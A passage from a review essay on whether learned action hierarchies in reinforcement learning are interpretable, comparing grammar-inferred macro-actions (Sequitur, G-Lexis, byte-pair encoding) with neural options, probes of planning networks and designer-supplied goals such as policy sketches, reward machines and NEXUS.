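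Advocates can reply that in all three uses the macro-action clears two disks out of the way, moves the disk beneath them, and starts restacking. This description refers to the disks' relative positions, so it applies whether the disk beneath is disk 3 or disk 5. It is true and would help someone predict what the macro-action does. But the restacking has different purposes. In the first and third uses, disks 1 and 2 return to disk 3 to complete a tower. In the second, they stop only briefly on disk 5 so that disk 3 can move to pole A, and they join it there by move 23.

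The reply also relies on a description that isn't in the grammar. The letters name poles, so a person has to watch the disks to see what is being cleared and restacked. The solution moves the two smallest disks together from one pole to another eight times, which takes 24 of the 31 moves. A person would probably see these transfers as one repeated step. But because the letters depend on the poles, the transfer is spelled baf from A to B, cdb from B to C, and fec from C to A, and Sequitur cannot connect the three spellings. Its rule I is used four times but covers only three of the eight transfers, because the use at moves 7 to 9 isn't a transfer.

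### Other grammars for the same solution

Some of these faults are specific to Sequitur, not common to compression in general. *Lexis* (2016) instead represents the hierarchy as a graph, in which arrows connect longer strings to the shorter ones they consist of, and tries to minimise a quantity such as the number of arrows. Finding the best graph is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly, so a greedy version, G-Lexis, starts with no intermediate strings and repeatedly adds the one that reduces this quantity most.

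If a string of length L occurs n times without overlaps, defining it once saves

nL − (n + L)

symbols, because n references and one definition of length L replace n full copies. For Sequitur's bafbcd, which occurs three times, the saving is 18 − 9 = 9. For the full three-disk transfer, bafbcdb, it is 21 − 10 = 11. That is the largest saving available in the five-disk solution, and bafbcdb is the macro-action that Lange reports for G-Lexis. With this single rule, the grammar has 20 symbols in total, one fewer than Sequitur's.

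Lange lists the macro-actions that both algorithms found in the shortest solutions for four to seven disks. Replaying each macro-action shows whether it moves a complete tower from one pole to another, which takes 3, 7, 15 or 31 moves for a tower of two, three, four or five disks.

| Disks | Sequitur: macro-actions | Of these, complete transfers | G-Lexis: macro-actions | Of these, complete transfers |
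|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

This is better evidence for the advocates than the rule that Lange and Faisal chose to illustrate. On this puzzle, an algorithm given no information about disks found only units that people would recognise as sub-tasks. The problem with the middle of the solution remains, however, because the second use of bafbcdb, from move 13 to move 19, crosses the same boundaries as before. G-Lexis also needs separate rules for the same transfer between different poles.

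Lange called the growing number of Sequitur's rules "very alarming" because the same procedure solves the puzzle for any number of disks. A straight-line grammar has no loops and can't express that procedure, so each additional level of recursion needs its own rules.

Another remedy is k-Sequitur, which makes a rule only if a pair occurs at least k times, so ordinary Sequitur is 2-Sequitur. A higher k is supposed to prevent accidental repetitions from becoming rules, which matters when the record comes from an agent that is still making mistakes. 2-Sequitur reduced the 63-move solution for six disks to 11 symbols, and 3-Sequitur reduced it to 29. With k at 4, the compression rate stayed constant as the number of disks grew, but Lange judged that this setting structured the sequence worst. The designer's choice of k therefore partly determines how many units there are and how long they get.

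No algorithm was best on every task. Lange also used grammars to build options instead of macro-actions, in the four rooms that Sutton and colleagues introduced. Moves now failed 10 per cent of the time. Lange derived the grammar from 100 runs by a trained agent, recorded the cell where the agent stood whenever a rule ended, and built an option leading to each of the four most common cells. The options from Sequitur's rules led through the hallways, and new agents learned about as fast with them as with the hand-made hallway options. G-Lexis did worst on this task. Its rules were longer, and its options could start in only a few cells.

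These options partly answer the objection that grammars leave out the world, because a person can check each option's condition, which is arrival in a particular cell. But Lange had to go back to the record of states to find those conditions, and one of the four cells was just the goal.

### What the experiments measured

Most of Lange and Faisal's experiments are about learning speed. In the Towers of Hanoi, the agent receives a reward only when it finishes, so an agent limited to single moves wanders for a long time before it learns anything. Lange and Faisal gave other agents the macro-actions from one optimal solution. On five and six disks, these agents learned considerably faster and their results varied less. In Lange's thesis, an agent without macro-actions needed around 20,000 attempts to settle on a solution for five disks, and an agent with them needed about 25. Lange explains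 that the gap is so large because the macro-actions are pieces of the optimal solution, so the agent only has to put them in order.

Reusing macro-actions from an easier puzzle on a more difficult one is a harder test, and the results are mixed. In Lange and Faisal's paper, macro-actions from the four-disk puzzle sped up learning on the six-disk puzzle. In the thesis, agents that used macro-actions from a puzzle with one disk fewer got stuck on solutions of 46 moves instead of 31 for five disks, and 105 instead of 63 for six. Lange suggests that the macro-actions kept the agents from exploring enough.

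Another likely cause is that the macro-action is tied to particular poles. With an even number of disks, the smallest disk first goes to the spare pole, and with an odd number it first goes to the target. The only macro-action from the four-disk solution is abd, which moves two disks from A to C. The six-disk solution begins with those three moves, but abd never occurs in the five-disk solution, where every a is followed by an f. A person who had learned to move two disks would use different poles. The macro-action can't be adapted in that way, so it helps with six disks but hinders with five.

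For their grid task, Lange and Faisal took a single run by a fully trained agent, inferred a grammar from it with 2-Sequitur, and gave new agents the grammar's two or four most frequently used macro-actions. The new agents learned faster. Macro-actions also helped when they came from agents that had trained for only 25 or 75 episodes and still played imperfectly.

In another version, the agent has no expert to copy. It practises, infers a grammar from its own behaviour, adds the macro-actions, practises again and infers a new grammar. Lange and Faisal describe the results as competitive and note that the outcome depends on how often the grammar changes and on settings such as k.

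These results show that macro-actions can be useful, but not whether people can read them. As evidence of readability, Lange and Faisal give a picture of the rule bafbcd, with the explanation quoted above, and some statistics on how the grammar changes during training. The statistics track how much the grammar compresses the agent's record and how evenly it uses its symbols. Lange and Faisal also compare the agent's five most used rules with those from an optimal solution by counting the single-letter changes needed to turn one string into the other. As the agent learns, its rules come to resemble the optimal ones.

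Lange found something similar with four disks, where the optimal solution yields one macro-action. Sequitur found an average of 3.4 macro-actions after the first grammar update and 1.4 after the eighth. Meanwhile, the agents' solutions shrank from about 151 moves to 17, close to the optimum of 15.

These measures of stability are encouraging because a reader who has learned the units won't have to learn new ones after every update. But a grammar can settle on units that nobody understands. Lange and Faisal's target was the grammar of the optimal solution, which with 2-Sequitur includes the rule that stops one move short. The evidence that people can read the units is therefore one rule from one puzzle, explained by its own inventors.

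### Byte-pair encoding and robot skills

Later work replaced Sequitur with byte-pair encoding, a compression method from 1994 that now divides text into tokens for large language models. It counts all pairs of neighbouring symbols, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Each merge amounts to a production rule with two symbols on the right, so byte-pair encoding also builds a grammar. Unlike Sequitur, it counts pairs across all the records before each merge, and it keeps the intermediate units.

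In the five-disk solution, six pairs tie as the most frequent, with four occurrences each. If the method always merges the tied pair that appears earliest, it produces Sequitur's four macro-actions plus two intermediate units, ba and bafbc. If it starts with cd instead, its next merge can produce cdb, which moves the two smallest disks from the spare pole to the target in three of its four uses. The units a reader sees here therefore depend on an arbitrary choice between tied pairs, though ties matter less in a large collection of records.

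Yunis, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Subwords as Skills*, applied the method to simulated robots. A robot's actions are not letters but lists of numbers, such as the turning force at each joint, and they hardly ever repeat exactly. The method therefore has three stages:

1. It sorts the actions from the demonstrations into clusters of similar ones, by default twice as many clusters as the robot has independent directions of movement. The four-legged robot in one test has eight, which gives 16 clusters. Each action then becomes the symbol of its cluster.
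2. Byte-pair encoding builds a large vocabulary of phrases from these symbols.
3. The method keeps only 16 phrases. It takes the earliest-merged phrases that are ten actions long, and moves on to shorter ones only if there are too few.

The last stage is necessary because byte-pair encoding produces many overlapping phrases, and an agent choosing among near-duplicates explores badly. The 16 phrases then become the agent's actions on a new task.

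Extracting the skills for a maze took about 3 seconds. A method by Pertsch and others, which trains a neural network to represent stretches of ten actions, took about 36 hours on the same hardware. Agents with the extracted skills also did well in the maze and in a simulated kitchen, where the competing methods mostly earned no reward, although results varied widely between runs.

Yunis and colleagues argue that their skills are interpretable because the list is finite and a person can look at all of them. The neural method chooses from a continuous range of skills, which can't be fully listed. They ran each skill for 100 steps, much longer than an agent would, and printed pictures of the results. The four-legged robot's skills were movements in a straight line and turns in both directions, with various radii. The robot arm's skills included reaching, pulling and pushing. They suggest that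 one "might be used" for reaching a light switch and that another could help to open a door.

The argument favors grammars over methods with a continuous range of skills, but not over neural options in general. The option-critic also has a finite list, with only eight options in each Atari game. A robot following a fixed sequence issues the same commands every time, but their effect depends on its position and what is within reach. The pictures show what a skill did from one starting point, and the suggested uses are guesses by the system's developers.

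Two features that advocates praise in the Towers of Hanoi are missing here. A reader can't tell what a skill does from its ten cluster numbers and has to watch the robot instead. There is also no tree, because the last stage discards the hierarchy and keeps a flat list. Yunis and colleagues found, however, that a tokeniser without a hierarchical vocabulary performed worse, so the hierarchy helps the program select skills even though the user never sees it.

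They also criticise Lange and Faisal for an action set that keeps growing. This seems only partly fair, since Lange and Faisal switch off the old macro-actions whenever they infer a new grammar, and kept at most five in their own tests. The criticism fits Christodoulou and colleagues better, because they keep the existing macro-actions when they add new ones. Some of their Atari agents' macro-actions were over 100 moves long.

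In *Action Abstractions for Amortized Sampling*, Boussif, Ezzine and colleagues (2024) applied byte-pair encoding to the recorded actions of programs that build objects step by step, such as RNA sequences letter by letter. They call the resulting chunks "potentially interpretable" because the chunks reflect patterns in successful objects. In their best setting, a chunk appeared on average in 69 per cent of the high-reward RNA sequences. Chunks from two standard reinforcement learning agents averaged only 23 and 29 per cent, slightly below the 31 per cent for chunks from a program that chose letters at random. Boussif and colleagues explain that such agents concentrate on a small part of the possible solutions. Byte-pair encoding can only find patterns that the recorded actions contain, so an agent that has learned one narrow trick will yield chunks that describe that trick. How often a chunk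 occurs also doesn't show whether a biologist would recognise it.

*PRISE* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) combines a grammar with neural networks. One network uses the camera image to assign each robot action one of ten codes. Byte-pair encoding then builds a vocabulary of 200 tokens from the codes. When the agent chooses a token, a second network converts each of its codes into a movement, using the current image. On eight unfamiliar tasks, with five demonstrations each, PRISE raised the average success rate by 9.2 per cent over the best competing method, but the experiments did not measure readability.

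A token in this system is a fixed sequence of codes, but the same code can move the arm differently when the cup is somewhere else. This makes the tokens more flexible than the macro-actions of Lange and Faisal, and it removes the main reason for calling a macro-action easy to read. Someone who sees that a token consists of codes 3, 3 and 7 knows its complete grammatical structure but still needs a neural network to find out what the robot will do.

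## The case for options learned by neural networks alone

Neural options respond to the state, so they suit sub-goals better than macro-actions do. But people can learn what an option is for only if training produces several options that do different things and last long enough to watch. When agents learn options from reward alone, often either one option does everything or the agent switches options at nearly every step.

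### Why options collapse

*When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) points out that primitive actions can already achieve the optimum. An agent that maximises only reward therefore ultimately gains nothing from options that last more than one step.

The option-critic's rule for learning when to stop an option makes this worse. The update depends on A, the value of continuing the current option minus the value V of choosing again. If the top-level policy always chooses the most valuable option, V is that option's value. A is then zero while the agent runs the best option and negative while it runs any other, so the update can make stopping more likely but never less likely. Suppose two options are worth 10 and 9.9 in a doorway. An agent running the second gets A = −0.1 and learns to stop it there, although switching gains only 0.1. Top-level policies usually choose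 at random sometimes, which lowers V a little and makes A slightly positive for the best option, but errors in the value estimates can easily outweigh such a small margin.

One option can also take over. In the option-critic, every option may start in every state, and each sub-policy can learn an action for every state, so a single option can solve the whole task. *Attention Option-Critic* (Chunduru and Precup, 2022) reports an example from the four rooms, with four options and a goal in the north hallway. One option ran 88 per cent of the time and another 12 per cent, while the other two never ran. The options also kept changing after the agent had learned the task, so a label that fitted an option might not fit it after more training.

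Bacon and colleagues described their two options in Seaquest as easy to interpret. Chunduru and Precup report that the option-critic's options in that game degenerate as training continues, which weakens one of the best early examples of a readable neural hierarchy.

### Costs, regions and attention

Harb and colleagues' remedy, a deliberation cost, charges the agent a small amount η each time an option ends. In the stopping update, A becomes A + η. With η at 0.5, the option worth 9.9 gets −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4, so the update now makes it last longer. Longer options also spread the cost over more steps. If an option continues with probability κ at every step, its average cost per step is

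(1 − γκ) η

With γ = 0.99, an option that always stops after one step incurs a penalty of η per step, while one that continues nine times out of ten incurs about 0.11η.

Harb and colleagues argue that longer options are easier to interpret because one identifier stands for many steps of behaviour. This does shorten the description of a run, but a long option can still combine the end of one sub-task with the start of another, as Sequitur's longest rule did in the Towers of Hanoi. The penalty for ending an option also doesn't prevent one option from controlling the whole run, since an option that never ends never incurs it.

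The size of η is also hard to choose. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, note that a low cost may fail to stop the constant switching, while a high one can hold the agent to an option after a better one has appeared. The agent can't find the right cost by maximising its return, because any positive cost lowers the return, which makes zero the best choice. Ammoura and colleagues instead tie the cost to the gap in value between the current option and the best alternative, so the agent keeps an option while it is clearly the best and can drop it once another is as good. In a simulated pinball task where the goal moved after 250 episodes, agents with the new cost succeeded in 52 per cent of the next ten episodes, compared with 18 per cent for agents with a fixed cost. This is progress on adaptation more than on readability, and it shows that researchers were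 still working on collapse nine years after Harb and colleagues proposed their remedy.

Other researchers tried to tie each option to particular states. Sutton and colleagues' original definition of an option included a set of states where it may start, but the option-critic dropped this restriction because such sets are hard to learn by gradient descent. *Options of Interest* (Khetarpal, Klissarov and colleagues, 2020) replaced the set with an interest function, which gives each option a number in each state. The agent multiplies the top-level policy's probabilities by these numbers, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If two options are equally likely under that policy and their interest is 0.9 and 0.1, the agent chooses the first 90 per cent of the time.

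In the four rooms, the interest functions came to favour different options in different regions. Most options learned to stop in particular rooms, while the ordinary option-critic's options stopped everywhere. The comparison was uneven, though, because both agents had a fixed top-level policy that chose uniformly among options, so the ordinary agent could not learn which option suited which room.

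In later tests the top-level policy learned as well, and the options still specialised. In a three-dimensional room with a red box, one option turned the agent around to look for the box and the other walked up to it. Most people would recognise these as sub-tasks. In another test, a simulated cheetah earned reward for running forwards, and one option dragged its limbs while the other took long hops. When Khetarpal and colleagues reversed the reward, the dragging option specialised in moving forwards and the hopping option in moving backwards, so the label "hop forwards" would no longer have fitted the second option. The evidence of interpretability was Khetarpal and colleagues' own reading of pictures and videos. They also wrote that interest functions overcome collapse only "to some extent".

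Chunduru and Precup instead gave each option a mask, which assigns every part of the observation a weight between 0 and 1. The option receives the observation multiplied by those weights. Training maximises reward and penalises masks that resemble each other or change abruptly along the agent's path. In the four rooms, an observation records only which cell the agent is in, so a mask is effectively a map of where the option can work. The four options now ran 20, 34, 8 and 38 per cent of the time, and their maps stayed the same when the goal moved.

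A map like this is easy to read, and Chunduru and Precup found that it mostly matched where the options were used, though an option still ran with probability 0.17 in states where its own mask was below 0.01. In Seaquest, the masks applied to features inside the network instead of cells, and Chunduru and Precup described the options more tentatively. One option "appears to focus" on the fish and divers near the middle of the screen, and the other seems to focus on the oxygen bar and the edges.

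The masks also show that a division people would choose may not suit the agent. When Chunduru and Precup assigned each option one room by hand, the agent learned more slowly than with masks it learned itself. They suggest that the hand-made masks left the agent no choice of option, so every option had to be good before the agent could do well. The learned masks depended on more than reward, though. Chunduru and Precup chose the weights for the two penalties that gave the most diverse options, judging diversity partly by looking at the results.

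*Going Beyond State-Reaching* (2026) applies a similar idea to sub-goals. A learned classifier decides when an option has reached its sub-goal, using only some features of the image. Agents with these sub-goals did better in all three test domains than agents whose sub-goals required the whole image to match. One classifier responds only to the player's position, so it also works in many rooms other than the one where the agent learned it. A person can express its condition in one sentence, such as "the player is in this part of the screen." But the same spot might hold a ladder in one room and nothing in the next, so a reader can know exactly when the option succeeds without knowing why the agent would want to be there.

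### Sub-goals inside a sequence model

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) make the strongest recent case for neural options in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. They first trained a network to predict what other agents would do, without using reward, and then looked for options inside it. The network was autoregressive, meaning that it predicted each observation and action in a sequence from the ones before it, as a large language model does with text.

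In one of the two environments, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant moved around a four-by-four grid with one wall cell and four cells of different colours, numbered 0 to 3. The agent controlled the ant's eight joints and had to visit colours in a given order. Visiting a wrong colour ended the episode, and the only reward came after the last correct visit. The training tasks were sequences of three visits, such as 0-3-2 or 2-1-3, and the test task was 0-1-2-3. None of the test's three transitions, from 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 3, appeared in any training task. The other environment was a seven-by-seven grid with eight colours, where each sub-goal was a fixed pair of colours to visit one after the other.

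The network trained on records of expert agents performing the training tasks, which contained no rewards or information about the agents' goals. But inferring that the ant is heading for blue makes its next moves easier to predict, so representing that sub-goal would help the network predict them.

To test this, Kobayashi and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict some property from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. Each probe took the 256 activations at one layer, computed a weighted sum for each possible sub-goal, and converted the sums into probabilities. Training the probes required correct labels, which the researchers had because they had set the tasks.

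They tried the probes only in the grid. Accuracy rose from 30 per cent to about 50 per cent around the middle of the network, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing among the four possible sub-goals. Some errors were unavoidable, since an agent's first steps towards red may be the same as its first steps towards green. The probes gave the correct sub-goal a higher probability as the agent moved on.

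A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain some information, but the network may not use it. Researchers therefore also carry out causal interventions, which change the activations and record what happens to the behaviour. Kobayashi and colleagues altered the activations e at one layer as follows:

e ← e + U e

U is a matrix, a table of numbers that turns one list of activations into another. Each sub-goal had its own matrix, trained using the labels while the original network stayed frozen. When the matrices were applied in the order of the test task, the agents completed it with a high success rate, although those transitions had never appeared in the network's training.

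The interventions worked best near the middle of the network, whereas probes could still read the sub-goal close to the end. The best place to read a sub-goal may therefore not be the best place to change it. The interventions' success shows that sub-goals can steer the network. But because each matrix was trained to produce the right behaviour, this success doesn't prove that the network represents its sub-goal in the same way without intervention.

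### A second network that learns when to switch

So far, the researchers had supplied the sub-goals and the moments to switch between them. They next added a second network, the metacontroller, to discover both without labels. At each step t it proposes a code z̃_t, a list of eight numbers. A switching unit outputs a value β_t between 0 and 1, which determines how much of the proposal to adopt:

z_t = β_t z̃_t + (1 − β_t) z_(t−1)

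Here z_t is the code at step t and z_(t−1) is the code at the previous step. The old code stays unchanged if β_t is 0, the proposal replaces it if β_t is 1, and values in between mix the two. For example, if one number in the old code is 0.8 and the proposal for it is −0.4, a β_t of 0.25 gives 0.25 × (−0.4) + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.5.

Another part of the metacontroller converts the code z_t into a matrix U, which changes the frozen network's activations as before. While the code stays the same, the matrix doesn't change, and the network keeps pursuing the same sub-goal while responding to each new observation. The code and the frozen network together work like an option's sub-policy, and the switching unit works like its stopping rule.

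During training, the part that proposes codes receives the whole record, including the future, because early moves often don't reveal where an agent is going. The switching unit receives only the past, so it can still work when the agent acts on its own. Training minimises the error in predicting the expert's actions plus a penalty, weighted by α, for codes that carry a lot of information. The penalty measures how far the distribution of proposed codes departs from a standard bell curve. When β_t is 0, the proposal has no effect, so it can match the bell curve without making the predictions worse. The metacontroller therefore learns to switch only when a new code improves its predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

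After training, β_t stayed close to 0 for long stretches and jumped to nearly 1 when the expert moved to a new sub-goal. This divides the record into stretches with one code each, a segmentation that Kobayashi and colleagues call "essentially perfect" in the ant task. They show three runs in which the switches line up with the true changes of sub-goal. Nothing in the objective pushed the switching unit toward values near 0 or 1, and the ant's movements are continuous, so the data had no obvious breaks to copy.

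The result depended on keeping the first network frozen. When both networks trained together, most values of α led to a single switch at the start of the sequence, so one code stayed in force for the whole episode, which is option collapse again. This is probably because a network that is still learning can adapt until it needs only one code for an entire task, whereas a frozen network already represents the sub-goals separately. With the frozen network, a range of values of α gave switches that matched the sub-goals. Kobayashi and colleagues judged which results matched by inspecting the switching patterns.

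Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train a policy that chose codes for the test task, and the agent learned to complete it. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the original network's individual actions did not learn the task within a million episodes, because randomly varying single actions succeeded only about once in a million attempts. CompILE, an earlier method that also divides demonstrations into segments, failed too. An agent whose metacontroller had to choose a new code at every step started relatively well but couldn't improve, which suggests that the codes' duration mattered.

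### Reading the codes

A reader needs to know what an option does as well as when it ends, and the evidence that readers can tell what it does is weaker. A code of eight numbers doesn't mean anything to a person, so Kobayashi and colleagues looked for codes they could name. They let the ant move with randomly drawn codes, selected runs in which it visited only one colour, and kept the codes that were active when it arrived. They named a code "go to blue" if it was active when the ant reached blue.

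They then inserted these codes into other runs, with the coloured cells in different places. At step 30, when the ant might already be heading somewhere else, they switched to the code for a chosen colour. The ant reached that colour in 36 per cent of runs, compared with 23 per cent without the intervention. In a harder test, they asked for colour 1 straight after colour 0, a transition missing from the training tasks. Success rose from 10 to 24 per cent.

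These increases show that the codes influence where the ant goes in unfamiliar situations. Most neural options have less evidence to support their labels. The videos and pictures of earlier options showed only that an option and a behaviour occurred together. Even so, anyone who predicted from the label "go to blue" that the ant would reach blue would have been wrong in nearly two thirds of the runs.

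Kobayashi and colleagues attribute part of this to noise in how they collected the codes. For example, a code might have been active when the ant happened to reach blue. The policy trained by reinforcement learning must have found more reliable codes, because the ant has to get four colours right in a row. But that policy was trained to choose codes that earn reward, which doesn't give the codes names.

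The environments also favoured the method, because the researchers built every task from a few discrete sub-goals, so there was a correct segmentation to find. Many tasks have no single correct segmentation. Someone loading a dishwasher might divide the job by object, by rack or by trip to the table, and a switching unit that matched one of these divisions would not match the others.

In the grid, the units the metacontroller discovered depend heavily on the records. Colour 1 always followed colour 0 in the training tasks, colour 3 always followed colour 2, and so on. The metacontroller treated each pair as one unit, which matched the researchers' labels, but a person watching the agent could also count two sub-goals, "go to colour 0" and "go to colour 1". The pair is one unit because its parts always appear together in the records, which is also why a grammar would give it a production rule.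 The metacontroller's penalty on information is a form of compression, so the two approaches have more in common than their advocates usually suggest. The main difference is that the grammar compresses moves, while the metacontroller compresses whatever the first network has learned to represent, including where the agent is going.

The records also came from experts that pursued one sub-goal after another. The first network still learned to represent the sub-goals when some of the experts' actions were random. The metacontroller was more sensitive to this randomness. Its codes improved as the demonstrations became cleaner, so Kobayashi and colleagues removed the randomness before training it. An agent that is still learning, or a person who hesitates and changes plans, would provide much messier records. Lange and Faisal's macro-actions were useful even when they came from half-trained agents,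 although their usefulness doesn't show whether they had a clear meaning.

No published replications of the experiment appear to exist yet. Kobayashi and colleagues warn that their method's large advantage came from a controlled setting, and leave larger models, including language models, to future work.

### Plans in networks that play Sokoban

Research on the puzzle game Sokoban supports the neural position in a different way. The player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable, and planning ahead helps. The networks learned from reward, without sub-goals, demonstrations or a built-in hierarchy.

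Earlier research had found signs of planning in one such network, a recurrent one that carries information from one step to the next. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that the network solves 4.7 per cent more levels if it receives the first image ten times before it has to move. Extra computing time should help a planner more than a program that only reacts to the screen, but the improvement alone doesn't show what the plan is.

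Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used linear probes to read the network's plan from its activations, one square of the board at a time. They used one set of probes for the agent's future path and another for the routes of the boxes. The probes' output, when drawn on the board, forms a path that a person can follow. This is easier to read than a list of codes because it describes the plan using the game's own squares and boxes.

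Bush and colleagues then tested whether the network acts on these plans. They made levels with a short route and a long route to the same place, and added the directions that the probes had learned to the network's activations. In some levels they tried to make the agent plan to walk the longer route, and in others to push a box along it. In the examples they show, the internal plan changes to the longer route. They also repeated the interventions with random directions of similar size. This comparison is important for faithfulness because it helps to separate the effect of altering the plan from the effect of damaging the network. The Sokoban interventions are a better test of whether the network uses what the probes find than those of Kobayashi and colleagues, who trained their matrices to produce the behaviour, because the Sokoban probes were trained only to read the plan.

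*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* examines the network's weights and describes parts of the network that hold planned paths and others that extend them. This description could explain how the network arrives at a plan, whereas a probe only shows the plan at one moment.

These findings show that a network trained on reward can contain something a person could recognise. They are weaker evidence that neural options are readable, because the Sokoban network has no options. Its plan applies to one level, and the probes don't divide it into reusable units with a start and an end. A grammar's parse tree does show units but, unlike the probes, it doesn't show where the agent is going.

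The Sokoban probes and those of Kobayashi and colleagues can also find only what researchers have thought to look for, because someone had to decide that the future path or the next colour was worth decoding and provide examples with correct answers. Newer tools for language models are meant to avoid this by translating activations directly into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward descriptions that are faithful or easy to understand. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), at the AI company Anthropic, argues that inspecting activations directly is becoming more urgent because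 language models may be doing more of their thinking without putting it into words.

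## The case that people supply the meaning

Kobayashi and colleagues chose the name "go to blue" by watching where the ant went, because training had given them only a list of eight numbers. Lange and Faisal's grammar gave them the string bafbcd, and they added the explanation about disks themselves. On a third view, people usually supply the meaning in this way. A unit of behaviour becomes meaningful when someone ties it to a name, goal or reward that people understand, whether or not a grammar found it. If so, designers could supply the meaning before training instead of looking for it afterwards.

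### Names and goals supplied before training

An early way to do this was the policy sketch, a short list of named sub-tasks for each task. Andreas, Klein and Levine (2016), in *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, used sketches in a crafting game modelled on Minecraft. The sketches for making planks and making sticks both start with "get wood" and continue at a crafting station. Each name has its own neural network, which is used in every task whose sketch includes that name. The network chooses actions until it chooses "stop", and then the next network on the list takes over. The agent earns a reward only for the finished product, not for getting wood.

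The agent receives no information about what "get wood" means. If Andreas and colleagues had replaced the name with G0034 in every sketch, as McDermott recommended, training would have gone the same way. The network learns to fetch wood because that is what the tasks with this symbol have in common. The useful information therefore comes from a person's decision about which tasks share a step, and the English name only tells readers what that person had in mind. The sketches also don't specify where a step ends. If "get wood" always came before the same second step, the first network could carry out both steps and the second could stop immediately.

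After training, the agent completed 89 per cent of its tasks, compared with 47 per cent for the option-critic. When given sketches of two unfamiliar tasks, it completed them 77 per cent of the time without further training. This suggests that the networks do roughly what their names describe, because these tasks required them to work in new combinations. But the option-critic had no sketches, so the comparison with it mainly shows how much the sketches help.

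Reward machines supply goals instead of names. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020) point out that people usually have to program the reward function, but the agent sees only the function's output. They give the agent the program's structure as a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of stages and moves between them when certain events occur. For the household robot, the stages might be "looking for the cup", "holding the cup" and "finished". The machine would return to the first stage if the robot dropped the cup, and give a reward when the cup reached the sink.

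A reward machine can express loops and choices, which Lange and Faisal's straight-line grammars cannot. More importantly for a reader, its events can be conditions in the world, such as a cup being in the gripper. But somebody has to specify those conditions. The experiments also measured how fast and how well agents learned, not how well people understood them.

### Readable goals and rules in NEXUS

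*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) presents NEXUS, a system that combines a readable top-level policy with named skills whose goals are readable. One of its main tests is Seaquest, a game in which a submarine shoots enemies, rescues divers and surfaces for oxygen. The agent receives the positions of these objects instead of the screen image. Its three skills are "fight enemies", "rescue divers" and "surface". Each skill is a neural network with its own reward function, written as code that a person can read. All three learn from the same experience, so the rescue skill can learn from a diver that the submarine picks up while fighting.

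In the most transparent version, a fixed program chooses a skill at every step:

1. If oxygen is low or the submarine has collected all the divers, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight enemies.
3. Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue divers.
4. Otherwise, fight enemies.

Oxygen is low when it falls below 10, and an enemy is close when it is less than 40 pixels away. Suppose the submarine has plenty of oxygen and two divers on board, and a shark is 30 pixels away. Oxygen isn't low but an enemy is close, so the submarine fights. If the shark disappears and a diver is available, it switches to rescuing. If oxygen drops to 9, it surfaces, even if another shark is close. A reader can predict that choice from the rules, and anyone who disagrees with it can swap the first two rules.

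The NEXUS rules are symbolic, but they aren't an inferred grammar. Each rule links a condition to a skill instead of building a longer sequence from shorter ones. A language model derived the rules from the game manual, not from recorded behaviour, and the researchers then revised them. The rules don't specify the order in which skills will occur. If people find NEXUS readable, that is evidence that supplied goals and explicit rules aid interpretation, but not that compression discovers meaningful units.

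Emunds and colleagues measured how simple the rules are by comparing them with those of NUDGE, an earlier system whose rules choose individual actions. One NUDGE rule makes the submarine fire left if it is facing left and a visible enemy is on its left at the same depth.

| Seaquest policy | Rules | Conditions | Average checks per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.56 |
| NEXUS, fixed rules | 4 | 4 | 3 |
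| NEXUS, rules with a learned choice | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The third column of figures is the average path length described earlier. The four outcomes of the fixed rules take 1, 3, 4 and 4 checks, which average 3 if all four are equally likely. Emunds and colleagues made the same assumption about NUDGE's 16 rules and got 377 checks in total, or 23.56 on average.

The NUDGE figure is probably too high. It includes every condition of every rule above the one that applies, but a reader can stop checking a rule as soon as one of its conditions is false. Emunds and colleagues did allow for such shortcuts in the NEXUS figure. If every failed NUDGE rule failed at its first condition, the total would be 166 checks and the average about 10.4. NUDGE would need between three and eight times as many checks as NEXUS, depending on how early its rules fail.

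A bigger difference is how much of the behaviour the two sets of rules cover. NUDGE's 46 conditions determine when the submarine aims, fires and dodges, whereas NEXUS leaves all of this to neural networks. Emunds and colleagues acknowledge this and describe three levels of decreasing transparency:

- the choice of skill, which a reader can trace to a single rule,
- the goal of each skill, which its reward function states in readable code,
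- the individual actions, which remain neural.

Emunds and colleagues claim to explain why the agent runs a skill and what it trained the skill to achieve, but not how the skill works. Someone who wants to know when the submarine will fire would learn more from NUDGE's rules. They also use the counts in place of a study with human readers, which they leave to future work.

The version with a learned choice is less transparent, although it scores better in the table. Its rules only determine which skills are allowed, and they often allow several at once. A neural network then picks the one with the highest estimated value. When Emunds and colleagues replaced this choice with a random one, performance fell notably in both Atari games they tested. The network's choices therefore matter, but the count of 2.5 checks doesn't include them.

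The fixed rules didn't reduce performance in Seaquest. Agents with them averaged 2,229 points and 12.4 rescued divers, compared with 1,361 points and 4.8 divers for agents that used the same basic learning algorithm without a hierarchy. The agents without supplied goals had mostly learned to shoot enemies, although the manual describes rescuing divers as the aim. NUDGE scored only 47 points in Seaquest, but it beat the fixed rules in the platform game Kangaroo, by 1,522 points to 1,030.

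### What it costs to supply goals

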